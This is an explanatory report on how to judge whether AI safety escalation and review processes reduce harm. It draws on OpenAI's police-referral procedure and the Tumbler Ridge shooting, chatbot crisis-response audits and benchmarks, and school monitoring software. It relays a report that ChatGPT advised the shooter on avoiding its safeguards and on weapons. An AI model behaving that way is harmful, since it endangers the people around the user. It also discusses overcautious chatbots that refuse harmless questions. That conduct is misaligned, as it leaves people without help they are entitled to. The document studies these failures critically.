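# Evidence standards for whether AI safety escalation and review processes reduce harm

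## Escalation and review processes for AI systems, and what it means to say they reduce harm

Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems have set up procedures to catch dangerous conversations, models and actions before they cause harm. An *escalation process* passes a flagged conversation, account or AI action to someone with more authority or expertise, inside or outside the company. In a *review process*, people or software examine a case, a system or a decision before or after it takes effect. An *intervention* is what someone does in response, such as closing an account or calling the police. One procedure often includes all three, so two people who disagree about whether "the process works" may be talking about different parts of it.

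There are four main kinds of escalation and review process for AI systems. In the most familiar, software flags a user's conversation, such as one in which a ChatGPT user describes shooting a classmate, and an employee reads it and decides what to do. In review before release, a developer might ask biologists to try to get instructions for a pathogen out of a new model, and delay the launch if they succeed. A third kind monitors AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line, while they work. For example, a second model might check every command from a coding agent and block one that would delete a customer database until an engineer approves it. Incident reporting comes after the event. A hospital that finds its AI triage tool sent home a patient with a heart attack, for example, tells the developer and the regulator so that other hospitals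 can check their own tools.

These differences matter when measuring an effect. A chatbot company handles an enormous number of conversations but releases only a few major models a year. An incident report filed at one hospital protects future patients at other hospitals.

### OpenAI's procedure for users who may be planning violence

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT users who may be about to hurt someone. As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions that would meaningfully enable violence and to direct people in distress to crisis services. The later safeguards concern the account and the person behind it.

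OpenAI's process begins with automated detection. The company monitors what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as threat or no threat), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Outsiders can also report content, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*.

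Trained staff then review what the software has flagged. They consider the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. A reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, escalate it for more detailed human review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence.

If the breach warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once. It may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Most enforcement ends here, and nobody but the company and the user hears of it.

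Only some cases go on to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The post does not list the criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time.

A parent can link an account to a teenager's, and if the software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification, without sharing the conversation. In April the company also promised to let adult users name a "trusted contact". CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* lists further steps announced in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated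 on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. It plans to tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason.

Companies largely set their own threshold for calling the police. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, found that US and Canadian law permit but do not require a provider to disclose messages in an emergency, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to inform the authorities promptly of serious threats to life or safety. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, OpenAI's staff disagreed about where to set the threshold. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, investigators wanted to notify the police far more often than the 15 to 30 or so times a year that was then usual, while the legal team wanted more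 privacy for users. The company worried that officers who arrive unannounced can distress a young person and the family.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then shot herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant there (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The other two were Van Rootselaar's mother and half-brother.

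OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and human reviewers examined it, but the company did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and told the police about it. O'Leary did not say when that account was opened. She added that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria and would now refer the banned account to the police. The reviewers in June 2025 were therefore applying an earlier procedure than the one published in April 2026.

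OpenAI admits that much, but the internal argument is a little less certain. About a dozen employees discussed the case and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, wrote that OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of events.

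The contents of the conversations are harder to establish. Mother Jones has since reported, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), that ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, advised the shooter on avoiding its safeguards, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to show the exchanges to provincial officials. The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about them, and OpenAI has asked a court to review that order.

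By early September 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, accusing the defendants of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. Its central assertion, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, is that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." (The RCMP is Canada's federal police force.) Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but this admission about the company's conduct does not establish what a call would have achieved.

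### What a complete claim contains

The province's assertion concerns one decision about one person. A company that says its safety process works is making a broader claim, about many decisions and many people, and a claim of that sort is complete only when it has five parts:

> Process P reduces harm H, in population U, over period T, compared with C.

"Our new protocol makes users safer" sounds like such a claim. Most of the parts are missing or vague.

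| Part | What the short sentence offers | One way to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| P, the process | "Our new protocol", which could mean the software, the reviewers or the rules for calling the police | Referral of flagged threats to the police under OpenAI's present criteria |
| H, the harm | "Safer", with no indication of the danger | Deaths and serious injuries from attacks by ChatGPT users |
| U, the population | "Users" | Everyone living in Canada |
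| T, the period | Nothing | The two years after the change |
| C, the comparator | "New", which hints at an older protocol | The criteria that OpenAI applied in June 2025 |

A more specific version of the claim is that referring flagged threats to the police under OpenAI's present criteria, rather than those of June 2025, reduces the number of people living in Canada who are killed or seriously injured in attacks by ChatGPT users in the two years after the change. This example is invented and may well be false, but someone could in principle check it, unlike the original claim.

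Filling in the parts also requires choices that the short sentence leaves open. "Users" is the wrong population for a process meant to prevent attacks, since it should mostly protect the people near the user. At Tumbler Ridge they were schoolchildren and relatives. The period matters because a ban can delay an attack without preventing it. Someone who checked six months after the June 2025 decision would have found no shooting and might have counted the decision a success. "Safer" could mean safer from attack, from suicide or from an unwarranted visit by armed police, and a protocol could easily reduce one of these risks while increasing another.

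OpenAI has published a claim with some of these gaps. On 30 October 2026 it announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and that these "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". The process is clear enough and the harm is roughly clear, but the population and the comparator are missing. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not give the number of users or conversations the referrals came from, the countries involved, the number of arrests or the figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a report in early 2027 on the effectiveness of its safeguards, but has not listed the measures it will use.

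### Counterfactual, comparator, bias and confidence interval

Four terms recur whenever people test claims of this form.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people or systems without the process. If you take a painkiller and your headache is gone two hours later, the counterfactual is how your head would have felt by then without the pill. You can't observe it, because you did take the pill, so to show that the pill worked you have to estimate it from something else.

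A *comparator* is the alternative you compare a process with, such as no process or the previous one. Your verdict on the process depends on which comparator you choose. For example, a 25-minute drive to work is quick if your old route took 40 minutes, but slow if the train takes 15.

*Bias* is an error that pushes results in one direction, however much data one collects. If bathroom scales read two kilograms too heavy, averaging a year of readings will not correct the error. Surveying people at a gym to estimate how often a whole town exercises has the same fault.

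A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that shows how much chance could have affected it. Researchers usually construct it so that, if they repeated the study many times, 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. If 52% of 1,000 randomly chosen voters favour a candidate, the 95% interval is about 49% to 55%, so the poll is not enough to tell whether she has a majority.

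A confidence interval normally takes no account of bias. A poll of 100,000 people at one candidate's rallies would have a very narrow interval but would overstate the candidate's support. For a safety protocol, the interval may matter more than the estimate. If a study estimates a 20% fall in attacks, with an interval from a 50% fall to a 30% rise, the protocol may have helped a great deal, done nothing or made things worse.

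The province's sentence about one telephone call is a counterfactual claim, and the known facts include evidence for and against it. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health problems. Within the two years before the attack, they had also seized firearms there and then returned them at the lawful owner's request. A report from OpenAI might have changed a decision about those guns, or it might have led to another visit like the earlier ones. US prosecutors have since charged a man with conspiring in the attack. According to their complaint, he and the attacker began exchanging messages about preparing it in November 2025, five months after the ban, so officers who visited in June might have found no plan to interrupt.

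Other cases are just as hard to interpret. Mint's summary of the Wall Street Journal report also describes a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building. OpenAI did not report him either, and its employees know of no violence by him since. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed on messages in which, they allege, he discussed killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI cited this case in October as one of two examples of its "positive difference". The man's lawyer denies his guilt, and whether the boy would have come to harm without the referral is unknown. Researchers can, however, estimate how often harm follows with and without a process across many cases.

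Anyone trying to show that an escalation or review process reduces harm must first choose a measure of harm, or a proxy that is easier to observe. They can then offer several kinds of evidence. Adoption and activity figures record how many organisations use a process and how many cases it handles. Some studies compare the level of harm before and after a process starts, and others compare people or places that have the process with similar ones that do not. Randomised trials assign the process by chance. For harms too rare for a trial to detect, developers use simulated cases and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting). Investigators review single incidents, experts judge a system or procedure, and systematic reviewers gather all the studies on a question and grade their reliability.

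## Harm, and the measures that stand in for it

Suicides and attacks by a chatbot's users are rare, happen where the company cannot see them, and may come months after the conversation that gave a warning. Companies therefore tend to report measures other than harm. A *process measure* is a count of what the process does, such as flags raised or cases referred (OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in one quarter). A *surrogate measure* is an outcome that is easier to observe than harm and that people assume tracks it, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are safe.

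A fire service can collect all three kinds of figure. The number of free smoke alarms it installs is a process measure, the share of homes with a working alarm is a surrogate, and deaths in fires are the harm. More working alarms should mean fewer deaths, but this needs checking because the households that accept a free alarm may be careful ones that were already at lower risk.

### From a flag to an averted suicide attempt

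Suppose a chatbot company shows the number of a crisis line to users who seem suicidal. The number prevents an attempt only if several things happen in turn. With invented figures, the chain might look like this:

1. The software flags 1,000 people.
2. Of these, 900 see the crisis line's number.
3. Of those 900, 90 contact the line.
4. Of those 90, 2% (1.8 people) would otherwise have attempted suicide.
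5. The help they get averts a quarter of those attempts.

> 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.45 attempts averted

That is about one attempt averted for every 2,200 people flagged. The company would probably report that 90% of people at risk saw the crisis line, which makes the process sound nearly perfect. But showing the line to everyone at risk would raise the attempts averted only from 0.45 to 0.5, while doubling the share of people who contact it would raise them to 0.9.

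The figures in the last three steps are also the hardest to find out. If each could be as low as half or as high as double the value above, the process could avert between 0.06 and 3.6 attempts per 1,000 people flagged, while the company's 90% figure would stay the same.

This chain is a simplification. It assumes that none of the 90 would have contacted the line anyway, and it ignores any good that the chatbot's own reply does. It also leaves out people who never mention suicide. Insel (2026), in *Chatbot Safety*, writes that most people who die by suicide deny any intent when clinicians ask them. (Insel is a psychiatrist who used to run the US National Institute of Mental Health.)

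### The audit of Ash

Ash is a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) looked for users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to Ash and got no crisis resources. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, so this is largely a company's audit of its own product. Its strength is that it used 20,000 real conversations from users who had consented, half from September 2025 and half from December.

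The chatbot Ash can give users a helpline number, and a separate classifier reads their messages and can display a banner with crisis resources. To find cases that both safeguards had missed, the researchers had an AI judge assess every conversation four times. It marked 800 conversations as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. The classifier had already caught 456 of them, and clinical psychologists read the other 344. They found signs of risk in 80, and in 77 of those the chatbot had provided crisis resources itself. Both safeguards missed the remaining three (0.38% of the 800), all of which involved self-harm rather than suicide.

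Stamatis and colleagues describe this rate as a lower bound, because no human read the conversations that the AI judge did not flag. The test was also less sensitive in December, because the judge had to flag a conversation in three of its four readings before a psychologist saw it, whereas in September one reading was enough.

The rate also depends on the denominator, though it is low in every case. The 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk, and without those the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%. Among the 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed, the chatbot missed 3, or nearly 4%, which is ten times the rate for all 800.

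A "miss" here means that the user did not get crisis resources, which is weak evidence of what happened to them. In one of the three cases, Ash gave no helpline number but talked the user through an urge to self-harm, and the user later commented that the urge had gone away. The audit counted this as a failure, but it would have counted a user who saw the banner, ignored it and was badly hurt as a success.

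### Simulated crises

Simulations let researchers test many chatbots on the same crisis without putting anyone at risk. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Most of its authors work at Scale AI, which evaluates AI models and supplies data for training them. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and settled on a list of about ten things that a good reply should do, weighted by importance. Three AI judges scored the replies. The best model satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Replies that the clinicians had revised or written themselves scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria.

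The models rarely produced harmful content, but they were less good at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, 70.3% of those for directing the person to help and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Even when a model fully recognised the crisis, its response omitted at least one of the clinician's recommended resources or safety steps 35.3% of the time.

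Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations behind that last figure. Of these, 94.5% contained some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service, but most of the replies were incomplete or generic. UA.News' *In 35% of test dialogues, chatbots did not direct people in crisis*, which relays an article in TIME, misread the figure as meaning that the models offered no useful resources in those conversations.

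DistressBench also exposes a weakness in simpler tests, which check only whether a model refuses or says something harmful. One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of the conversations. The simpler tests would have passed all of these replies, even though a person in crisis would have received no answer.

One weakness of DistressBench is that longer replies tend to score higher. The top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moves the top model from first place to seventh. Some of the extra words may be useful, since a safety plan takes space. But a person in crisis may not read 747 words, and a simulation with a fixed script cannot show whether they would. Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores correlate with real-world harm.

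Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies AI behaviour, published a larger simulation in August 2026. It simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and generated over 50,000 conversations between them and 77 versions of AI models. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. Because the same simulated users talked to different models, differences in the models' scores are unlikely to come from differences in their users, as they easily could if the users were real.

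Newer models did much better. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so they may have behaved differently in the apps that most people used. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages do not estimate how often real users get a bad reply.

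According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce also found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then write the suicide-themed story they asked for. This reply would pass if the surrogate measure were whether a reply mentions a crisis line.

### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI can measure replies in its own traffic. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that an update had reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic, with a 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm. An undesired reply is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines for such conversations.

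The post does not report how common undesired replies were in ordinary use before or after the update. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. In a million conversations, the first would prevent undesired replies in 65,000 and the second in 650.

OpenAI supplemented the traffic estimate with two other tests of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. On an automated test, the updated model scored 91% and its immediate predecessor scored 77%, so the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. All three results show improvement, though they use different comparators and different conversations. Any two clinicians disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable in roughly a quarter of cases, so the standard is somewhat imprecise.

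The largest gain was in an automated test of conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, where the score rose from 27% to 92%. This gain should be discounted somewhat because OpenAI built such tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Almost any other model would score higher than those models on cases chosen this way.

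OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further progress from updates that help the model detect risk that builds up gradually. Safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in internal tests, but this figure also lacks a baseline.

The October post also gives a widely quoted estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this is over 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users. The estimate shows how many people might need help, but not whether they got it. It would also go up if OpenAI's software became better at spotting such conversations, even if no more users were suicidal.

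The four evaluations cover only the early part of the chain from flag to averted harm:

| Step | Invented figure | What the four evaluations measured |
|---|---|---|
| The system notices the risk | 1,000 people flagged | Ash's classifier caught 456 of the 800 conversations that an AI judge marked (Stamatis and colleagues); the median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising a crisis (Rein and colleagues) |
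| The person gets a good reply or sees a crisis line | 900 | Three misses in the Ash audit; DistressBench's other scores; the behaviours that Transluce counted; the fall in undesired replies at OpenAI |
| The person contacts the line | 90 | Nothing |
| The person would otherwise have attempted suicide | 2% of the 90 | Nothing |
| The help averts the attempt | A quarter | Nothing |

Evidence from elsewhere on the later steps is thin. Insel knows of one study, by the online mental health service Koko, of whether people follow a chatbot's or website's suggestion to contact a crisis service. About a third of users said they would. Nobody verified how many did, and Insel thinks the number is probably far lower. Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US service that counsels people by text message, confirms that some people have contacted it after hearing of it from a chatbot, according to UA.News.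 She says it is still unclear how effective such referrals are.

### When a surrogate can replace harm

Medicine has long used surrogates, because waiting for patients to die or recover takes years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a surrogate can replace the outcome that matters. Applied to a safety process, they are roughly these:

- The process changes the surrogate.
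- The surrogate predicts harm.
- The process affects harm only through the surrogate. If you know someone's result on the surrogate, learning whether they went through the process tells you nothing more about their risk.

The last condition is P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S), where Y is harm, S is the surrogate and Z is whether the person went through the process. This condition is by far the hardest to meet, and a correlation between the surrogate and harm does not show that it holds.

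Suppressing extra heartbeats is the classic example of a surrogate that failed. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors prescribed them hoping to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, after checking that the drug suppressed their extra beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Echt et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1991). The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms.

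This result is about drugs and does not show that crisis messages are dangerous. But a chatbot's safety process could fail in the same way if it affects people by some route other than the one being measured. For example, a company might make its chatbot show a crisis line in every risky conversation and then end the conversation. The company would score perfectly on a surrogate that counts how often the crisis line is shown, but some users might be worse off because they lost the chance to talk.

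Researchers test a surrogate by collecting many trials that measured both it and the real outcome. If the trials with the largest improvements in the surrogate also had the largest reductions in harm, the surrogate is probably trustworthy for similar treatments. None of the four evaluations above measured harm, so they cannot be used for this test. Even a surrogate that passes can stop working once developers train their models to score well on it, which is why Rein and colleagues warn against training on their criteria.

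Surrogate measures are more useful for rejecting a system than for proving that it helps. If a chatbot readily gives suicidal users instructions for killing themselves, its developer should fix it without waiting for a study of deaths. The improvements that Transluce and OpenAI report are good reasons to prefer the newer models, but they are much weaker evidence of whether those models have prevented any suicide attempts, or how many.

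### False alarms and the base rate

So far the chain has covered only people who were at risk. Software also flags people who are not at risk, and when danger is rare, they can far outnumber the people it flags correctly. The *base rate* is the share of screened cases that are dangerous.

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its software flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A human reviewer reads every flagged case and keeps the flag on 80% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones.

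| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| After the software | 90 | about 100,000 |
| After the reviewer | 72 | about 1,000 |

The software is right about 99.9% of harmless users, yet fewer than one in 1,000 of its flags is correct. The general formula, with p for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, is:

> Share of flags that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

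The reviewer greatly raises the share of dangerous users among those who remain, but about 14 of every 15 are still harmless. For most of the remaining users to be dangerous, the reviewer would have to keep fewer than 72 of the 100,000 harmless ones. A stricter reviewer would probably also dismiss more dangerous users, in addition to the 18 already dismissed. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was missed at a similar point, after reviewers had examined her account.

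OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its October 2025 post. It compares its system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate.

The problem is much milder when what the software is detecting is more common. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal intent. At that rate among the 100 million users, the same software would correctly flag 135,000 people and wrongly flag about 100,000. More than half of its flags would be right, but only in the sense that the person had talked about suicide, and most people who do so will not attempt it.

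Published evaluations rarely give a false-alarm rate. Stamatis and colleagues measured only misses, which they considered the most clinically worrying errors. Their results do show that software can easily raise false alarms. Of the 344 conversations that their AI judge flagged and Ash's classifier did not, the psychologists found no risk in 77%. These false alarms came from the research judge, and no user saw them. The false-alarm rate for Ash's own banner is unknown.

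### Harm that the process causes

The harm a false alarm causes depends on the response to it. Showing someone an unnecessary helpline number wastes a few seconds of their time, but a visit from armed police can be frightening and occasionally dangerous. Claims about safety should ultimately be about *net harm*, which is the harm that remains after a process, including any harm the process itself causes.

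One harm of review is lost privacy, which affects nearly everyone the software flags. In the example above, reviewers read the private conversations of about 100,000 harmless people to find 90 dangerous ones. Some of the harmless people will have been writing fiction or making a bad joke, and others will have been confiding something they had told nobody else.

Police contact affects fewer people but can do more damage. In an opinion piece for Police1, a US news site for police officers, a former emergency dispatcher argues against letting chatbots call the emergency number on their own. Software might mistake dark humour or song lyrics for a suicide note, and pranksters could exploit it to send officers to someone else's house, a practice known as swatting. The chat service also often has no reliable address for the user, so officers could go to the wrong place. Human reviewers like those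 OpenAI uses should catch some of the misreadings, but they cannot supply a missing address.

A process can also do harm during the conversation itself. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a chatbot that abruptly switches from a warm exchange to a scripted refusal may leave a distressed person feeling rejected and less willing to seek help. They offer a theory and some users' accounts, but no data on how often this happens. The harm is plausible enough to be worth measuring, especially because many safety tests reward refusal.

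Cautious chatbots can also fail to answer harmless questions directly. When Stamatis and colleagues asked which US state has the highest suicide rate, along with three similar low-risk questions, the GPT-5 models always answered directly, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. A support chatbot may have good reason to ask why someone wants to know. But a test that counts only harmful replies doesn't show whether a chatbot is being sensibly cautious or has become useless to a worried friend or a student.

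The most serious harm from escalation may be that people stop confiding in chatbots. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, while her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how bad things were. Her case supports escalation because an alert might have brought help, but she might have told the chatbot nothing if she had expected it to alert someone. Other people could move to a service with no monitoring, or run a freely available model on their own computer. Warning requirements may also have discouraged people from talking in therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards linked an increase in homicides to US laws that require therapists to warn potential victims.

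A few more invented numbers show how this could change the verdict. Suppose police contact prevents a quarter of the attacks planned by the 72 dangerous users the reviewer refers to them, or 18 attacks. Now suppose the policy becomes widely known and 30 of the 100 dangerous users stop disclosing their plans. The software flags 63 of the remaining 70, the reviewer refers about 50, and the police prevent 13 attacks. Suppose also that six other people avoid the chatbot, which would have talked them out of violence, and go on to attack someone. The process now prevents a net seven attacks, and police still visit about 1,000 harmless people.

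The company would see its software flag 63 dangerous users instead of 90, which could easily look like a fall in the number of people planning attacks. To find out what had happened, it would need to know what became of the people it wrongly referred and of those who went quiet or left, and it does not normally collect information about either group.

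## Adoption and activity counts as evidence

A company that runs an escalation process may never learn what became of the people it flagged, but it always knows how many customers it has and how many alerts it sent. Companies often present these figures as proof that a process works. *Adoption evidence* is the inference that a process works because many organisations use it, use it heavily or like it. The argument has two premises:

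> 1. Many organisations use the process.
> 2. They would stop using it if it failed.
>
> Therefore, it works.

A product's popularity is sometimes good evidence that it works. If a spam filter stopped working, its users would find junk in their inboxes the next morning, and many would switch to another. Buyers of a process meant to prevent suicides or shootings get much less feedback, so its adoption is weaker evidence that it works.

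### Monitoring software in schools

Many American schools pay a company to monitor what pupils write and search for on school accounts and laptops. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that 88% of teachers in a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, said their school tracked pupils' online activity in some way. OpenAI runs a similar process for ChatGPT, but a school knows its pupils and can talk to them the next morning, so results from schools are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

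One of the main suppliers, Gaggle (2021), described its procedure in a letter to three US senators. Software scans the emails, documents and chats in pupils' school accounts. A reviewer reads each flagged item with the surrounding text and passes anything worrying to a second reviewer, who decides how urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school about less urgent items and phones about immediate threats. If nobody at the school responds after three attempts and a child's life seems to be in danger, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child. In the 2020–21 school year, it made 20,085 emergency calls and sent 340,306 email alerts. About 1,500 school districts were customers, so the argument's first premise is true.

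### Whether a school would notice a failure

The second premise depends on a school being able to tell if the software is failing. Vancouver Public Schools in Washington state uses Gaggle heavily. Between October 2023 and October 2024, nearly 2,200 of its pupils, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of an alert, according to the Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025). Many of the alerts were serious, but others were false alarms, triggered by things like an essay about the importance of consent.

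Suicides are far rarer than alerts. *Adolescent Suicide* (Hynes, 2023), a post on Gaggle's blog, gives the US suicide rate at ages 15 to 19 as 11.8 per 100,000. At that rate, Vancouver's roughly 22,000 pupils would average 2.6 suicides a year, and the real average should be lower because younger children have a lower rate. Even with an average of 2.6, about a quarter of years would have one suicide or none by chance alone. Staff could easily credit the software for such a year even if it had no effect, and they would have no way to tell.

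Districts may not try to measure the effect. Officials in Owasso, Oklahoma, which has used Gaggle since 2016, told the Associated Press that they do not track the software's efficacy but believe it has saved lives. Cincinnati schools tried Clairity, an app that analyses a child's speech for signs of suicide risk. A reporter obtained records from 65 school districts and found that none of the schools using the app could prove that it worked, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Cincinnati leaned hard into a youth mental health app, with sobering results*. The Center for Health Journalism's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* reports that more than 80 schools had used the app by the time its maker vacated its office and took down its website.

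### Other reasons to buy and keep the software

A school might keep the software even if it suspected the software was failing. If a pupil died, an administrator who had renewed the contract could at least point to the software instead of having to explain why it was cancelled. Gaggle appeals to this worry directly. In its sample press release for schools, which it attached to its letter to the senators, the company promises to help districts save lives "while also protecting their liability".

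Parents and funders also reward visible action. *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025), an opinion piece in Education Week, describes district leaders under pressure from fears of gun violence, demands for safer schools, and government grants that make security technology attractive. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Six of the companies explained how to apply for government grants to pay for the service, and only one published its prices.

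Some buyers set a standard that is very easy for the software to meet. Cincinnati's chief information officer, whom Gaggle quotes in its marketing, said that stopping one tragedy would justify the cost. A district that reasons this way has reason to renew its contract if it believes the software has stopped just one tragedy.

A district can also drop software for reasons unrelated to whether it prevents harm. Durham, North Carolina, tried Gaggle in 2021, and most staff who answered surveys found it helpful. But the school board voted to stop using it in 2023, after hearing that an alert had revealed a pupil's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. The board's concern was reasonable, but neither its vote nor the staff's approval shows whether the software prevented any self-harm.

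The weight of adoption evidence depends on how much likelier buyers are to keep a process that works than one that doesn't:

> Strength of the evidence = P(buyer keeps it, if it works) / P(buyer keeps it, if it does not)

Suppose 90% of users would keep a spam filter that works and 10% would keep one that doesn't. If you are 50% confident that a filter works, learning that one user has kept it should raise your confidence to 90%. Now suppose 90% of districts would renew monitoring software that works and 80% would renew software that doesn't. Learning that one district has renewed should raise your confidence from 50% to only 53%.

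Even across 1,500 districts, each further renewal adds very little evidence for the software, because districts hear the same sales claims, face the same pressures and lack the same information about outcomes. If they judged independently, the weak evidence from each renewal would add up, and even 20 renewals would bring your confidence above 90%.

Connecticut Public (2021) reported that Gaggle's claims about lives saved were vague but persuasive, and that the company's customer base had grown by more than 25% in a year. If the claims attract customers, the number of customers is not independent evidence for the claims.

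Early adopters may also differ from the schools that follow them. GoGuardian, another supplier, developed its self-harm alerts after a pupil died by suicide at a school testing its earlier software, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). A school that has just lost a pupil will probably respond to every alert with unusual care. Other schools may buy early because they already have enough counsellors to handle the alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at RAND, an American research institute, told the Associated Press that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors. The software could therefore work well at the schools that adopt it first but do little at those that buy it later.

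### Gaggle's count of lives saved

Gaggle's *Navigating an Ongoing Mental Health Crisis in Students* also claims that the company saved 5,790 student lives between July 2018 and June 2023, which sounds like a direct measure of harm prevented. Over the same period, Gaggle issued 98,611 urgent alerts, of which 43,579 concerned suicide or self-harm. Its reviewers began counting the lives they believed they had saved by warning schools of imminent suicide threats in 2016, according to Yoegel's *Saving Students' Lives* (2017).

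According to Railton (2021), in *Suicide & Self-Harm*, Gaggle counts a life as saved if the district reported that it was or if the pupil had written "a clear and definitive plan". Under the second criterion, Gaggle can count a pupil without finding out what happened after the alert. It told the senators that schools do not send back information about specific pupils, so it can check the count against little beyond what districts volunteer.

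The rule treats every pupil with a clear plan as one who would otherwise have died, but many would have lived. Some would have changed their minds, some would have survived an attempt, and a parent or friend would have stopped others. To estimate lives saved, Gaggle would need to know how many similar pupils die when no alert goes out.

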